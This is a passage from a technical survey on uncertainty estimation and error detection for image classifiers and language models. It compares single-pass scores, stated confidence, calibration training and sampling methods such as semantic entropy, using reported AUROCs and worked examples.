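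Averaging and measuring disagreement use the same passes but keep different information. Suppose three views of one photograph give "cone" probabilities of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59, and three views of another give 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80. A consistency score would rank the first photograph higher because its views barely disagree. Averaging would rank the second higher, at 0.92 against 0.60. The second prediction is more likely to be right, because its probability is at least 0.80 on every view, while the first stays near 0.60.

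Averaging can also improve on a single pass, because the original probability depends partly on chance details such as where an edge falls on the pixel grid. If the original image gives 0.95 but two shifted copies give 0.70 and 0.60, the first figure was probably too high by chance, and the average of 0.75 is a better estimate. Kalita and Singh explain the gain by saying that averaging improves the estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, while agreement adds a second, noisier measurement of the same thing. Another possible explanation is that right and wrong predictions respond differently to mirroring and shifting. The test that gave 0.515 used the six mild alterations, so it can't rule this out.

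The gain did not appear on the mixed set of 13 architectures, where average confidence and the MSP both scored 0.865 and agreement between the labels of the same copies scored only 0.742. Networks built for CIFAR-10 are usually trained on mirrored and shifted images, which may be why averaging over such copies worked better for them. Kalita and Singh conclude that someone who can run a few more passes may reasonably average them. That qualifies the view that one pass is enough, but it doesn't support a score based on disagreement.

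### Dropout and ensembles

The same pattern appears when the network changes and the image stays the same. Jaeger and colleagues left dropout on and ran each image 50 times. They then calculated one score from the average of the 50 probability distributions and another from their disagreement. The disagreement score, called mutual information, is the entropy of the average distribution $\bar p$ minus the average entropy of the $M$ individual distributions:

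$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If half the runs give "cone" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give "bollard" 0.9, the mutual information $I$ is 0.37. If every run gives both classes 0.5, $I$ is zero, even though the classifier's output favors neither class. Mutual information leaves out the uncertainty that all the runs share, which often accompanies errors.

The table gives the number of errors per 1,000 answered images, averaged across all thresholds, for a convolutional network tested on images similar to its training images.

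| Dataset | One pass (MSP) | Average of 50 passes | Disagreement of 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 |

Averaging beat disagreement on all six datasets. It cut errors by 31% on the tissue slides and 16% on the wildlife photographs, but by only 2% to 7% on the other four, a small gain for 50 passes. Part of the gain comes from more accurate classification rather than better ranking, because the measure reflects both. With a vision transformer, averaging helped on five of the six datasets but raised the figure for wildlife photographs from 86 to 113. On tissue slides that differed from the training data, the transformer's figure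 rose from 62.5 to 304.

Ensembles gained even less in the experiments by Kalita and Singh. Five final layers on one shared network reached an AUROC of 0.854, against 0.851 for a single final layer. However, the five layers received identical features and could differ only in how they weighted them. Independently trained networks make more varied mistakes, so a full ensemble of them might gain more. Jaeger and colleagues did not include full ensembles in their benchmark.

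They did find a fault in the baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and fixing it improves detection more than most of these gains. When one logit is far above the rest, a computer rounds its softmax probability to exactly 1, so all predictions rounded this way get the same score. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the MSP was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. Using 64-bit numbers needs no extra pass. Temperature scaling also reduces the rounding, and the logit margin avoids the softmax altogether. A multi-pass method that beats a rounded MSP may only be compensating for the rounding error.

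The choice of network can matter just as much. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* that a vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about. A competing network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, made too many errors among its most confident predictions to reach 99% accuracy at any coverage. Someone who needs a reliable confidence ranking might therefore do better to change the classifier than to run the same one several times.

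### How far the argument reaches for text

When a language model answers with a single token, the case for one pass is even stronger than it is for images. The first pass computes the exact probability of each answer, which repeated sampling can only estimate roughly. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7, ten passes will produce about seven yeses, give or take one or two.

This equivalence fails for longer answers. A model might give "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" a probability of 0.3 each. Whichever one it writes has a probability of 0.3, although the model puts 0.9 on Paris. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning recovers the 0.9. Written reasoning causes another difficulty, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it. Two attempts could reason differently and reach different answers, each with high confidence. How much this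 matters in practice is an empirical question.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, make the strongest case for single-pass scores on text. The researchers, who work at the bank JPMorganChase, tested ten language models on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. Their score uses both the average entropy $\bar h$ of the answer's tokens and the highest entropy $h_{\max}$ at any one of them:

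$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

CES stands for calibrated entropy score. $\hat F_0(h)$ is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers with an entropy of $h$ or less, so a CES near 1 indicates an unusually uncertain answer. The highest entropy helps when only one word is doubtful. In the ten-token sentence where the model gives "left" a probability of 0.5 and every other word 0.99, the average entropy is only about 0.12, while the entropy at "left" is at least 0.69. If 70% of reference tokens fall below the sentence's average entropy and 98% fall below its highest, the score is 0.83.

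In the standard version, the reference set contains only answers that a judge has marked correct. A second version uses all the answers, unmarked, and did at least as well. The published AUROCs for two of the models, averaged over the eight datasets, are as follows.

| Score | Answers generated | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| CES, no marking needed | 1 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
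| Semantic entropy | several | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Kernel language entropy | several | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Kernel language entropy refines semantic entropy by using degrees of similarity between answers instead of fixed groups. Across all 80 combinations, CES beat semantic entropy 72% of the time and split evenly with kernel language entropy. Villani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between CES and the best of the 17 methods. Plain perplexity comes within about 0.01 of CES for both models in the table, so the older score already contained most of the useful information.

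These results support single-pass scores less firmly than the image results do. All the AUROCs in the table are below 0.7, so one pass matches several partly because no method performs well. The statistical test can only distinguish methods whose average ranks differ by at least 2.8 places, so it could easily miss a small advantage. Villani and colleagues also used the same 500 answers to build the reference set and to measure performance, although this matters less for the version that doesn't use correctness labels. The answers were short, and none of the ten models was built to reason at length before answering.

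The tests by Ou and colleagues favour sampling. The two top-ranked scores, Deg and EigV, measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another. When models answered without reasoning, the probability of the whole answer, a single-pass score, ranked third. However, this ranking averages seven measures, three of which concern calibration.

For the smaller of the two Qwen3 models in these tests, with 1.7 billion parameters, the ranking results alone don't favour sampling. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.710 on trivia questions and 0.638 on programming problems, against 0.699 and 0.546 for Deg. Neither gap is large compared with its margin of error. On arithmetic problems, where about 98% of the answers were wrong, both scores were worse than chance. Deg did have a much lower calibration error on the trivia questions, 0.50 against 0.74. Part of its overall lead may therefore come from calibration,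 which rescaling a single-pass score can often improve without more samples. These results are for one small model and may not hold for the others.

If a single pass contains most of what sampling reveals, it should be possible to predict the result of sampling from that pass alone. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025) tested this in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, where the task was to match a table cell to the right Wikidata entry. They collected ten answers per question and calculated their entropy. They then trained a small regression model to predict that entropy from one answer's token probabilities and from how the LLM's prediction develops through the network's layers. Training needs the ten answers but no labels, and each later question needs only one pass. They report that the predicted entropy is highly effective at identifying questions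 the LLM often gets wrong.

Sampling also cannot catch some of the errors in their data. Each of the five models gave the same wrong answer all ten times on between 1% and 10% of questions. Gemma-2-9B did this on 10% of questions and gave varying wrong answers on another 9%. Sampling therefore gave no warning on about half of the questions that this model always got wrong. A regression model trained to predict the entropy of the samples will tend to miss the same errors.

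Single-pass scores will probably also miss many of the errors that a model repeats in all ten samples. An answer with a probability of 0.97 comes up ten times in a row about 74% of the time, and an answer with a probability of 0.8 only about 11% of the time. Ten identical answers therefore usually mean that the first answer already had a high probability, so the single-pass score is high even though the answer is wrong.

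## The case for asking the model how sure it is

The single-pass scores for text described so far all need token probabilities or other internal data. People who use a model through a company's online interface often receive only the words. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives this as one reason researchers began comparing several answers instead. Asking the model for a confidence number doesn't require internal data either, because the reply is ordinary text, and it takes much less computation than comparing several answers.

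Supporters can also argue that "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" is the right question to ask. A token probability depends on the wording, as with the three ways of saying "Paris", whereas a model asked this question could reply "90%" whichever wording it had used. After long reasoning, the reply could also reflect a doubtful step that the probability of the final word does not. Whether models do this has to be tested.

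### Ways of asking, and what they cost

Asking for the answer and a confidence score together takes the least computation. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used a prompt that requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. The probability and its label take perhaps ten tokens, which is several times the length of a one-word answer but adds only 0.1% to 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

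A separate follow-up question takes more compute, particularly if the software has to process the conversation again, but it can also be about an answer from a person or another model. P(True), which Kim and Kang trace to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), is one such follow-up. Its score can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a confidence number the model writes out is usually round. But the user needs access to a token probability to get the score, which removes the main advantage of asking the model, that it doesn't require such access.

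In the version that uses the most compute, a second run of the model reads the whole chain of reasoning and judges how likely the answer is to be right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each answer and up to 60,000 more for the judge. If the judge also reasons at length, it can use as much compute as answering the question again.

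Using a judge detected errors little better than asking the model to state its confidence with its answer. Del and colleagues tested three prompts for each method on three open reasoning models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters. In mathematics, a simple request for a confidence score had an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.738 for the best judge, which checked the reasoning step by step. The simple request did slightly better than every judge in the sciences, while in the humanities the best judge was ahead by less than 0.02. Telling the model to reflect on its certainty while answering lowered the AUROC in mathematics to 0.694.

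### Compared with sampling and token probabilities

Del and colleagues also measured how many samples it takes to match a single stated confidence score. They used 17 sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice, and drew ten answers to each question, each with its own reasoning and confidence. They then repeatedly picked smaller groups of these answers at random to estimate the results of drawing only two, five or eight samples. The agreement score is the share of samples with the most common answer. The averaged score is the mean stated confidence of the samples with that answer.

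| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |

The figures are AUROCs, averaged over the three models. "Sciences" includes health and economics, and "humanities" includes law and business. Outside mathematics, a single stated confidence score ranked answers about as well as agreement among five samples, with roughly a fifth of the compute. Even with eight samples, averaging the stated scores worked slightly better than counting matching answers. Averaging also worked better than measuring disagreement for the image classifiers in the previous section.

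Long reasoning may be part of the explanation, because a model that tries several approaches before it answers may resolve some uncertainty within one sample that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples. When Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with long and short reasoning at matched token budgets, agreement between samples was a markedly weaker signal of errors with long reasoning, while self-reported confidence remained a strong one.

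Results varied a good deal by subject. On law questions, a single stated confidence score had an AUROC of only 0.574, while agreement between two samples had an AUROC of 0.614. Agreement also did better on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Token probabilities, where available, are harder to outperform. Kim and Kang compared them with self-reported confidence for five open models on four sets of short questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability appeared much worse, at 0.568, when the answer followed the bare question. It was better than stated confidence, at 0.757, when the answer followed the prompt that had produced it.

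This may be one reason earlier studies disagreed about which score is better. The second reading is the relevant one for a system that scores its own answers, because it uses the probabilities the model computed as it wrote and doesn't require another run. For short answers, a user who can see those probabilities therefore gets a better ranking from them than from the stated number. Token probability was also better calibrated, with an error of 0.31 compared with 0.43 for stated confidence, but both errors are too high for any rule that treats the score as the actual chance that an answer is correct.

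Kim and Kang's tests did not include reasoning before the answer, and Del and colleagues did not measure token probabilities, so their results do not show which score is better for reasoning models. Neither group tested the largest commercial models, for which asking the model for its confidence is often the only option.

### A few values, mostly high

When asked how sure they are, models tend to use very little of the confidence scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of mathematics problems. For each model, fewer than 5% of the stated confidence scores were below 0.5. Most scores fell on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

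Qwen3-8B answered 59% of the mathematics test questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.34, and 45% of the general test questions, with a calibration error of 0.47. If the whole error came from overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 0.93 in mathematics and 0.92 on the general questions, nearly the same despite a 14-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

Rescaling can correct uniform overconfidence, but it cannot separate answers that received the same score. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in nine in ten of its right answers and eight in ten of its wrong ones, and 70% in all the rest. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, 74% of the pairs tie, 18% are in the correct order and 8% are in the wrong order. Counting a tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.55. If the model is right half the time, the system can answer either every question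 or only the 85% with the higher score. Sending just the least certain 5% to a person would mean choosing at random among the answers scored at 70%.

Some small models' stated confidence is almost uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence (2026)* summarises tests by Cacioli in which models with three to nine billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Entropy computed from a single pass separated right from wrong answers substantially better. Simple probes of the models' activations had AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where the stated confidence was close to chance. The models' internal states thus contained information about correctness that their stated confidence did not reflect.

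### Sensitivity to wording

Kim and Kang also gave models answers to rate. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that lists several accepted forms of each answer, replacing the first alternative form with the standard one raised the stated confidence by 0.11 on average, although both forms were correct. The standard form was much closer to what the models wrote themselves, so stated confidence may partly measure how familiar the wording is.

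The models barely distinguished a right answer from another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave the right answer a higher confidence score in 32% of pairs, the same score in 46% and a lower one in 22%, so they ranked the pair correctly 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Stated confidence did much better, at 70.2%, when the comparison included answers to different questions. It may therefore be better at identifying hard questions than at identifying the right answer to a given question. If so, a follow-up question about confidence would be a weak way to check an answer from another source.

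Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025), in *ConfProBench*, found similar instability in 14 models that handle both images and text. Each model gave the probability that a step in a worked science problem was correct. The researchers replaced words with synonyms, rearranged sentences or altered the image, and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged. The stated confidence changed by more than 0.01 on between 16% and 62% of steps, depending on the model. Even in the least stable model, it changed by more than 0.2 on only 9% of steps.

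Stability alone is a poor guide to the quality of confidence scores, though, because a model that always said 95% would be perfectly stable but wouldn't help detect errors. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its score less often than any other model, but gave correct steps a probability only 3 points higher than wrong ones. Gemini-2.5-flash changed its score on 39% of steps, but had a gap of 48 points between correct and wrong steps.

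For questions about images, it remains unclear whether asking the model how sure it is could replace some of the work of altering the input. HalluPrism doesn't settle this, because Prakash and colleagues compared their signatures with token probability and left the optional self-report scores out of their pass budget.

### Training a model to state better numbers

The main reply to these faults is that nobody trained the models to do this well. Ordinary training rewards a correct answer and ignores the number beside it. A method called RLCR adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

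$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

The average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, while 0.95 gives 0.36.

Wang and colleagues show why this reward alone may not spread the numbers out. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to what it actually tries. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes the confidence value $c_i$, $u_i$ the average reward for writing it, and $J$ the average reward over all the values the model might write. The training signal for the logit $\eta_i$ of that value is

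$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If the model writes "30%" in one of every thousand answers, the training signal is only a thousandth of the difference in reward, even when 30% is the right number. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of the 50 answers that were right and that answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong answers 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. Since 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues draw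 equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model is trained across the whole scale. It learns the confidence number from every answer but the reasoning only from correct ones.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AUROC, maths | Calibration error, maths | AUROC, general | Calibration error, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
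| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Each column averages results over eight sets of questions. Training on mathematics greatly improved the results in that subject, with almost no extra computation per answer. The gains carried over only partly to general questions, where a calibration error of 0.18 is still large. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error on general questions but made the ranking worse.

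A finer confidence scale also helped the trained models, up to a point. After both stages of training, the AUROC in mathematics was 0.796 when the model could output only "low", "medium" or "high", 0.841 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.861 with probabilities in steps of 0.05. Steps of 0.01 raised it only to 0.863, so about twenty values were enough for ranking, provided the model used them.

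Training a model to state its confidence does not always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a negative result from its planned attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to state a confidence based on agreement among its own samples. The training succeeded only after a later change to the method. People who can reach a model only through an online interface have the most reason to rely on its stated confidence, but they usually depend on the provider to do this training.

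### Adding a second sample

A user who cannot train the model can still combine its stated confidence with a few samples. Del and colleagues simply average the two scores:

$$\text{combined} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{agreement} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean stated confidence}$$

With two samples, agreement is 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't. If both samples answer that the cone is to the right of the car, with stated confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, the combined score is 0.96. If the answers are "right" and "left", the method picks one at random, and a stated confidence of 0.95 gives a combined score of 0.73. Two matching answers with stated confidences of 0.60 would rank higher, at 0.80. Stated confidence also separates the many questions on which both samples agree, which would be tied if scored by agreement alone.

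Two samples produced most of the gain. With two, the combined score's AUROC was 0.842 in mathematics, 0.802 in the sciences and 0.749 in the humanities, higher in each field than either score alone reached with eight. Six more samples raised these figures to 0.884, 0.820 and 0.770. The weights made little difference as long as both scores were included. Del and colleagues also found that the two scores' rankings of the questions differed most when there were few samples, which helps to explain why the first extra sample added the most.

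The average gain in mathematics, from an AUROC of 0.713 for one stated number to 0.842, probably overstates the benefit. A third of the weight in that average goes to 60 AIME problems, on which the AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.895 with wide margins of error. On the other two mathematics sets, which have more than 1,300 questions each, the average gain was 0.079, much closer to the 0.064 in the sciences and the humanities. The starting point was also lower than it needed to be, because these experiments used the instruction to reflect on certainty, which did worse in mathematics than a plain request.

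A gain of 0.06 to 0.08 is still larger than any the judges achieved. But a reasoning model has to generate another full chain of reasoning for the second sample, so the overhead factor is about 2, compared with very close to 1 for the stated confidence alone.

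## The case for sampling several answers

Stated confidence and token probability both come from a single attempt at the question. Advocates of repeated sampling argue that, in free text, one attempt mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about phrasing, as with the three ways of saying "Paris". Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, make the same point with "London is the biggest city in the UK" and "The largest city in the UK is London". A model that knows the answer might give each of four such wordings a probability of one quarter.

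A single-pass confidence score can be the same whether a model splits its probability evenly among four wordings of "London" or among four different cities. Sampling several answers can tell the two cases apart, because the samples all name London in the first case and name different cities in the second. The comparison needs no labelled examples or training.

### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. The model first answers the question $K$ times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another (entailment), then compares the answers. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so those two stay apart. Equivalent answers form a group, and the score is the entropy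 of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the samples in group $j$.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia ten times. Six answers name Canberra in various wordings, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers that all name Canberra give 0, and ten different cities give 2.30. Six votes for Sydney and three for Canberra would also give 0.90, because the score measures the spread and ignores which group is right.

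Another version weights each group by the probabilities of its wordings. If the probabilities of the Canberra wordings add up to 0.60, while "Sydney" has 0.15 and "Melbourne" 0.05, the shares become 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and the entropy falls to 0.70. The extra information seems to make little difference. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues with five samples per question, counting answers and weighting them by length-normalised probability both had an average AUROC of 0.765, so someone who can see only the text of the answers loses almost nothing by counting them.

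### Checking long answers sentence by sentence

Semantic entropy suits short answers. Ten generated biographies of the same person would nearly always differ in some detail, so each would form its own group and the entropy would be 2.30 however accurate they were.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, checks each sentence of the original answer against every sample. In one version, an entailment model estimates the probability $x_{ik}$ that sample $k$ contradicts sentence $i$, and the sentence's score is the average over the $K$ samples:

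$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_{ik}$$

If the biography gives Lyon as the birthplace and seven of ten samples clearly name another city, that sentence scores about 0.7. The next sentence, about the person's profession, may score close to 0. Unlike a single score for the whole text, these scores show the user which part of the answer to distrust.

Checking each of an answer's $n$ sentences against each of $K$ samples takes $nK$ checks, so ten sentences and ten samples need 100. If each sample has 250 tokens and each sentence 25, the checks read about 27,500 tokens, ten times as many as the model wrote. The computation is manageable with a small entailment model, but some versions use a large language model for the checks, which can then take more computation than the sampling. Putting the sample before the sentence in the prompt reduces the total to about 5,000 tokens, because prefix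 caching lets the software read each sample once for all ten sentences.

Errors in long answers remain difficult to detect. Kang and colleagues tested 15 methods on biographies written by Llama-3-8B and 12 of them on biographies by GPT-4o-mini, and most methods did worse on these biographies than on short questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.68 for both models, slightly lower than the 0.70 and 0.72 for the models' stated confidence. Villani and colleagues collected short answers, which seldom had a second sentence to check, and their single-pass score beat SelfCheckGPT in 80% of the comparisons on them.

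### Results on older and newer models

The best-known evidence for semantic entropy is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, who drew ten answers per question. Ciosek and colleagues fixed bugs in the code and followed the same procedure on Llama 2, which the original paper also tested, and on two newer models. Two of their four datasets contain general-knowledge questions, one has questions about a given passage, and one has arithmetic word problems. The model separately generated the answer being tested, with little randomness, so eight samples meant nine answers in all.

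| Model | Log-likelihood of the answer | P(True) | Semantic entropy, 5 samples | Semantic entropy, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.608 | 0.452 | 0.768 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.770 | 0.781 |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 0.678 | 0.727 | 0.759 | 0.777 |

These AUROCs are averages over the four datasets. Semantic entropy has the highest score on every model, but its lead over the best alternative shrinks from 0.16 on Llama 2 to 0.03 on Mistral Small when it uses five samples. Sampling worked about equally well on all three models, while P(True) went from worse than guessing to nearly as good as sampling. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a lead measured on a weak model may not carry over to a stronger one.

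The log-likelihood, the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, is also a fairly weak baseline because it penalises long answers. Kang and colleagues include a better single-pass score, MARS, which gives more weight to the words that contribute most to the meaning.

| Score | Answers generated | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, maths | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
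| MARS | 1 | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.735 |
| Semantic entropy | several | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.735 |
| SAR | several | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.835 | 0.764 |
| LARS, trained on labelled answers | 1 | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.852 | 0.840 |

Semantic entropy scores 0.02 to 0.04 higher than MARS on trivia but no higher on mathematics. SAR, which compares several samples and also gives relevant words more weight, scores 0.03 to 0.04 higher than MARS in all four columns. The largest improvement comes from LARS, a scoring function trained on labelled answers to combine the token probabilities of a single answer. It beats both sampling methods in every column. Someone with a few thousand labelled answers may therefore gain more from training a single-pass score than from drawing extra samples. Sampling is more attractive when there are no labelled answers.

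Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods and found that two sampling scores ranked first overall. But the results depended on the type of task and on whether the model reasoned before answering, so a method's average performance across tasks is a poor guide to how well it does on any one of them.

### What each extra sample adds

With few samples, semantic entropy usually underestimates the true spread because rarer answers may not appear. Suppose the model's real probabilities for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.90. Two samples give an entropy of 0 if they agree and 0.69 if they disagree. They agree 46% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.37. The average rises to 0.67 with five samples and 0.78 with ten.

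An underestimate would not affect the ranking if it were the same for every question, but uncertain questions often look certain by chance. In this example, all the samples agree 46% of the time with two samples, 8% with five and 0.6% with ten. Once this false agreement is rare, more samples help little. They still help when the model is only slightly uncertain, because an answer with a probability of 0.9 comes up five times in a row 59% of the time and ten times in a row 35% of the time.

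Ciosek and colleagues developed an estimator that accounts for answers the model has not yet given. It starts with a distribution over the possible probabilities of each meaning and updates it with each answer. With three possible meanings and the paper's usual settings, the expected entropy is 0.59 after two matching answers and 0.29 after ten, whereas simple counting gives 0 in both cases.

The estimator then uses the probability of each sampled wording. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.55 and "It's Canberra" 0.35, then their shared meaning has a probability of at least 0.90, and two samples are enough to show that the entropy is low. If the two wordings had probabilities of 0.05 and 0.03, the remaining 0.92 could belong to the same meaning or to others, so two samples would not be enough. Ciosek and colleagues report that the estimator needs this second step to perform well.

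| Samples | Standard semantic entropy | Ciosek and colleagues' estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 0.783 | 0.793 |
| 10 | not listed | 0.797 |

The figures are AUROCs, averaged over the three models and four datasets. Going from two samples to five raises the standard method's AUROC by 0.08, and going from five to eight raises it by less than 0.02. The new estimator does about as well with five samples as the standard method does with eight. Ciosek and colleagues report that it needs 41% fewer samples on average to reach the same AUROC.

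The first row slightly weakens the case for sampling several answers. With one sample there are no answers to compare, so the estimate depends only on how probable that answer was. It still reaches 0.703, against an average of 0.637 for the log-likelihood of the answer under test. Ten samples raise it to 0.797, so about two-fifths of the total advantage over the log-likelihood appears before any meanings are compared. The remaining gain of 0.094 is a fairer measure of what the other nine samples contribute, and half of it comes from the second sample.

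### When every sample repeats the same mistake

If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, the entropy will be 0 even though the answer is wrong. More samples can't solve this, because they only measure the model's consistency more precisely.

These repeated mistakes limit how good the ranking can be. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers for which all the samples agree, and $r$ the same share for right answers. If a right and a wrong answer both have an entropy of 0, they tie. Even if the score orders every other pair as well as possible, the AUROC can't exceed

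$$1 - w + \frac{rw}{2}$$

If all the samples agree on 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the limit is 0.725. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a system that answers only when all the samples agree would answer 82% of the questions and get 12% of those wrong. No stricter threshold could lower that error rate. The assumption of one half is plausible, since Bono and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B gave the same wrong answer ten times on about half of the questions it always got wrong.

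Kang and colleagues describe a version of the problem involving facts that change. A model without access to current information may keep giving the total it learned in training when asked how many goals Lionel Messi has scored this year. The answer becomes wrong as the season goes on, but the model's uncertainty stays the same.

Lowering the sampling temperature can also produce agreement artificially, because it makes the most likely tokens even more likely. If a single token decides between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the entropy falls from 0.90 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.1, although the model's knowledge is the same. Ciosek and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and Grewal and colleagues at 0.5, so a threshold chosen for one set-up would not suit the other.

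Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary made-up details that change from one attempt to the next. Supporters therefore reply that it wasn't meant to catch false answers that a model gives consistently. Single-pass scores have the same weakness, as Villani and colleagues acknowledge of their own. The objection therefore doesn't favour one pass over several, but it does mean that taking more samples is the wrong way to look for consistent errors.

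Evidence from outside the model might sometimes help. In tests by Kang and colleagues, a method that uses other language models had an AUROC of 0.933 on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics answers, compared with 0.735 for semantic entropy. On Llama-3-8B's trivia answers, the same method scored 0.632, while semantic entropy scored 0.799. Checking trivia answers with a Google search also did worse than semantic entropy on both models.

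### When the grouping goes wrong

The score also depends on the entailment model, which can separate answers that mean the same thing. The model Grewal and colleagues tested did not classify "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body" as equivalent, apparently because only the second mentions the body. If ten correct answers split evenly between two such wordings, the entropy is 0.69 instead of 0, the same as for an even split between Canberra and Sydney.

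Their alternative avoids the yes-or-no decision. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the uncertainty score is 1 minus the average similarity between all pairs of embeddings. The two mitochondria sentences have a similarity of 0.97, so they add almost nothing to the score. With five samples per question, this score matched or beat semantic entropy on all nine combinations of three models and three datasets.

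For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of general-knowledge questions, with each score at its best threshold, the embedding score accepted 78% of the right answers and semantic entropy accepted 65%. Grewal and colleagues take this as evidence that semantic entropy exaggerates uncertainty. But the embedding score also accepted more of the wrong answers, 26% against 17%, so part of the difference comes from a more lenient threshold. A fairer measure is the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which was 0.52 for the embedding score and 0.49 for semantic entropy. For the other models, the embedding score increased this gap by at most 0.07.

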